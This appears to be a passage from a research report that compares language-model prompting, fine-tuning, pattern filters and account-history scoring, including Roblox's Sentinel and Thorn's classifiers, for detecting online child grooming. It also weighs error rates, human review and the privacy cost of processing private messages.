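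Zero-shot models did poorly at predicting how severe the next conversation would be. GPT-5.2 predicted the most severe of five levels about 80 per cent of the time and was right in 18 per cent of cases. The best fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 0.548 at predicting when the abuse was about to get worse, only slightly better than the 0.503 for a program that always predicts the most common level.

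The strongest evidence specific to grooming concerns how people label the training chats. An and colleagues fine-tuned one version of RoBERTa on grooming chats with every message labelled "risky", and another with that label only on messages that introduced sexual topics or worked towards a meeting. Both versions caught all 69 grooming chats in the test, but the published scores imply that the first wrongly flagged about 60 per cent of the 11,733 harmless segments, and the second only about 40 segments. Labelling single messages takes far more work, and only 77 of the training chats had such labels. These labels also treat early trust-building as harmless.

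Indirect language remains difficult to classify after fine-tuning. In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, the model fine-tuned on decoy chats still misclassified more than 40 per cent of the significant- and severe-risk passages.

Fine-tuning on a related harm may not be a good substitute for fine-tuning on grooming data. Lyu and colleagues trained a detector on manipulative film dialogue and tested it on their own synthetic dialogues. It flagged at least 94 per cent of conversations at the three most abusive levels, but also 37 per cent of those at the lowest level, which represents normal interaction. Adding the synthetic dialogues to the training data raised macro-F1 on the film dialogue only from 0.674 to 0.688.

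### Examples, reasoning and intent

A platform can change a prompt in minutes, without collecting training data. On Roblox chat, adding examples to the prompt raised F1 by 2 to 6 points. Other prompting methods don't seem to have been tested on grooming, so the nearest evidence comes from research on mental manipulation, where one person covertly controls another's thoughts or emotions.

Three studies used the same collection of film-script dialogues. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques*, tested examples and step-by-step reasoning, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, first asked the model what each speaker wanted. Abdidizaji, Kowsher and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable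 Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation*, compared prompting with fine-tuning. All the models are now old. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Recall minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 69% | 35% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 | Examples | 70% | 35% | 0.36 |
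| GPT-4 | Step by step | 74% | 37% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | Intent first | 79% | 41% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 95% | 72% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | Examples | 98% | 71% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 95% | 77% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | Examples and step by step | 91% | 43% | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Zero-shot | 97% | 89% | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Examples | 92% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fine-tuned | 89% | 34% | 0.55 |

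Most of this doesn't show up in accuracy scores. Zero-shot Llama flagged nearly every dialogue and was still 70.5 per cent accurate, because about 69 per cent of them are manipulative.

With GPT-4o, neither examples nor step-by-step reasoning helped much alone, but together they cut false alarms sharply. Two students had written out the reasoning for 42 examples, so this method also needs some human labelling. The size of the gain is uncertain because Yang and colleagues probably tested the combination on a different selection of dialogues. The published scores imply that 61 per cent of the dialogues in that run were manipulative, compared with about 68 per cent in the others.

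Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step, without giving it examples, made its false alarms worse. Yang and colleagues examined the model's written reasons and found that it often misread fragmented or informal speech and treated a person's style as evidence of manipulation. Children's chat is full of such speech, so the same prompt could cause even more false alarms there.

Asking about intent first takes three requests, one for each speaker's aims and one for the verdict. It cut GPT-4's misses from 187 to 130 and raised its false alarms from 96 to 110. That amounts to 71 more flags, 80 per cent of them correct. The method did better than flagging more dialogues at random, since only 52 per cent of those GPT-4 had not previously flagged were manipulative.

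Ma and colleagues also checked 50 manipulative dialogues by hand and found that 82 per cent of the model's summaries of intent identified the right manipulator. They didn't check harmless dialogues, where a model might invent a bad motive. Film dialogue may suit this method especially well, because scriptwriters usually want the audience to work out what a character is after, while an offender wants to hide it from the child.

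The newer *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) follows the same approach. It has the model describe how each person behaves, including mismatches between words and actions, before naming the type of manipulation. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.27 with a zero-shot prompt to 0.42, compared with 0.39 when the prompt included examples and 0.34 when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. But recall fell from 0.31 to 0.20, so the model missed more manipulation. The method also uses non-verbal cues, which chat logs mostly lack.

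*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* cites more encouraging results for including examples in the prompt. In research on hate speech and emotion, models given examples performed as well as fine-tuned models. The manipulation results don't support expecting the same for grooming, because fine-tuning improved Llama far more than examples did, and manipulation resembles grooming more closely than hate speech does.

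### One behaviour at a time

A prompt could include separate questions about whether anyone requests secrecy, asks about a parent's whereabouts or suggests another app, instead of a single question about whether the chat is grooming. Each question concerns something visible in the messages, so the model doesn't have to infer a purpose. Reviewers could also use the answers to see why the system flagged a chat.

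Researchers have tested this on grooming only with older kinds of model, in Cook and colleagues' study of eleven behaviours, described earlier. Their fine-tuned classifier fell short of human labelling, and a zero-shot model scored poorly in a small test. No published study appears to have compared asking a current general-purpose model separate questions with asking it a single question.

Separate questions could easily increase false alarms, depending on how a platform combines the answers. Suppose there are seven questions, each with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, and the errors are independent. If one "yes" is enough for a flag, the overall false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13 per cent. If a flag requires two, the rate falls to about 0.8 per cent. The true rate with two would be higher, because friends who exchange secrets also tend to exchange usernames. Requiring two would also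 miss any excerpt that contained only one sign. Separate questions may also cost more, since each chat could need seven requests to the model.

### Fixed patterns for contact details

A simple program can detect some signs of grooming without a language model. Phone numbers, for example, have a recognisable form, so a program can find them with little computation and give the same result every time. A platform can combine this with a language model that detects slower patterns, such as growing isolation.

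*Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) reports that a dictionary-based filter got the best result in the PAN12 contest for picking out suspicious lines. Its entries were grouped by behaviour, including requests for data, isolation from adult supervision and references to age. However, that result depends on one expert's labels, and no study in this report measures how much combining word patterns like these with a language model reduces errors on grooming chats.

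A platform can also block contact details for everyone, which avoids having to judge intent. Roblox (2025) says its chat systems are designed to block phone numbers and usernames, with an exception for Trusted Connections. This approach inconveniences friends but avoids accusing anyone. People can get around it by splitting a number across several messages or describing it indirectly, and a model with more context could help detect this.

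### Scoring an account's history

Roblox's Sentinel is the most fully described system that scores users over time, though the details here come from Roblox itself. Sentinel turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with a collection of ordinary chat and a collection of 13,000 harmful examples. It ignores messages that resemble neither. In Roblox's example, "Where are you from?" matches the harmful collection, but one such question isn't enough to flag a user.

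An offender who sends mostly friendly messages would have a low average score, so Sentinel also measures skewness, which is high when a few scores lie far above the rest:

skewness = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)³

Suppose one user sends 97 messages that score 0 and three that score 1, while another sends 50 that score 0.02 and 50 that score 0.04. Both users average 0.03, but the first user's scores have a skewness of about 5.5 and the second's have a skewness of 0. Skewness alone isn't enough, because a user with 50 messages at 0 and 50 at 1 would also have a skewness of 0. Roblox says Sentinel also flags users whose messages strongly match the harmful examples overall.

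This approach is mainly meant to reduce misses. It should also avoid some false alarms, because Roblox built its collection of ordinary chat from its own users' messages, including their slang, and corrects for how much a person talks.

Roblox attributes 35 per cent of the cases it detected in the first half of 2025 to Sentinel. That figure isn't recall, because nobody knows how many cases went undetected, and the company gives no false-alarm rate. The harmful examples come from cases that moderators had already found, so Sentinel may be weakest on kinds of grooming that moderators overlook. Roblox also has an interest in presenting the system favourably. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) reports that the company released it while facing lawsuits and criticism over child safety.

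### Thorn's grooming classifier

Thorn, a child-safety organisation that supplies detection software to platforms, describes its own system in *New Technology to Help Companies Keep Young People Safe* (2023). According to Thorn, the system uses a language model trained on grooming-related text, with added classifiers that label each message, for instance as a question about age or a personal detail. It also gives the whole conversation a risk score. Labelling messages this way is similar to asking a model about one behaviour at a time, but it uses trained classifiers instead of prompts.

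Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict* (2025) announced a "grooming" label with a confidence score for each message, which platforms can use to decide which conversations to review first. Thorn says it trained its text models on real conversations. The topics it lists are sextortion, abuse material, sexual content involving minors, and access to children offline. Trust-building isn't on the list, although it may appear in the conversations.

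According to Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026), Thorn's customers processed 318.5 million lines of text in 2025, and its software classified 1.3 million of them, or about 0.4 per cent, as suspected child exploitation of any kind. Thorn doesn't report how many of those flags were correct or how many harmful lines the software missed, so the 0.4 per cent could reflect good precision, poor recall or both.

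### Trained reviewers

Both organisations send flags to human reviewers. Roblox says its analysts are typically former CIA or FBI agents and other experts, and that their decisions provide new examples for Sentinel. Reviewers can read the surrounding conversation and dismiss a false alarm before anyone acts on it, provided the platform keeps the number of flags manageable.

Human review does much less to reduce missed grooming, because reviewers normally see only what the classifier has flagged. Kaushik and Hasan acknowledge this limit in their study, where a model filtered the Roblox chat before people read it. Training on reviewers' decisions can prolong the problem, because the examples won't include any type of grooming that the system never flags.

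A platform can look for missed cases by having reviewers read a random sample of unflagged chats, but this is slow. The hypothetical classifier from earlier flagged 575 of 10,000 chats and missed 20 of the 100 grooming cases. Reviewers would have to read about seven flagged chats to find one case of grooming, and about 470 unflagged chats to find one the classifier missed. Using reports from children and parents to find missed cases requires less reviewing, although a child who trusts the offender is unlikely to make a report.

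### The privacy cost

Nearly every remedy that adds context requires a platform to process more private messages. Sentinel continuously captures chat from Roblox's users to score accounts over time. Almost all of these users have done nothing wrong, and many are children. With a longer message history, a false alarm also exposes more of someone's life to a reviewer.

Thorn replies that its classifiers are meant for unencrypted spaces where users can expect a company's rules to apply even to one-to-one messages. This argument is reasonable for public game chat, but less convincing for private messages between 12-year-olds, who are unlikely to have read the rules.

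Roblox responds that its automated analysis is only for finding potential harm, and that analysts assess only concerning cases. This limits how much analysts read, but not how much the company collects. A platform could collect less by keeping a running score and deleting the messages behind it, but a reviewer would then have little evidence for correcting a false alarm.

Running the model locally, as Kaushik and Hasan did, reduces a privacy risk rather than these errors, because no outside company receives the chat. A platform could also run a small classifier on the child's phone, so that messages leave the device only after a warning. But the classifier would then have no access to what the same adult has written to other children, which is the evidence that makes an account's history useful.
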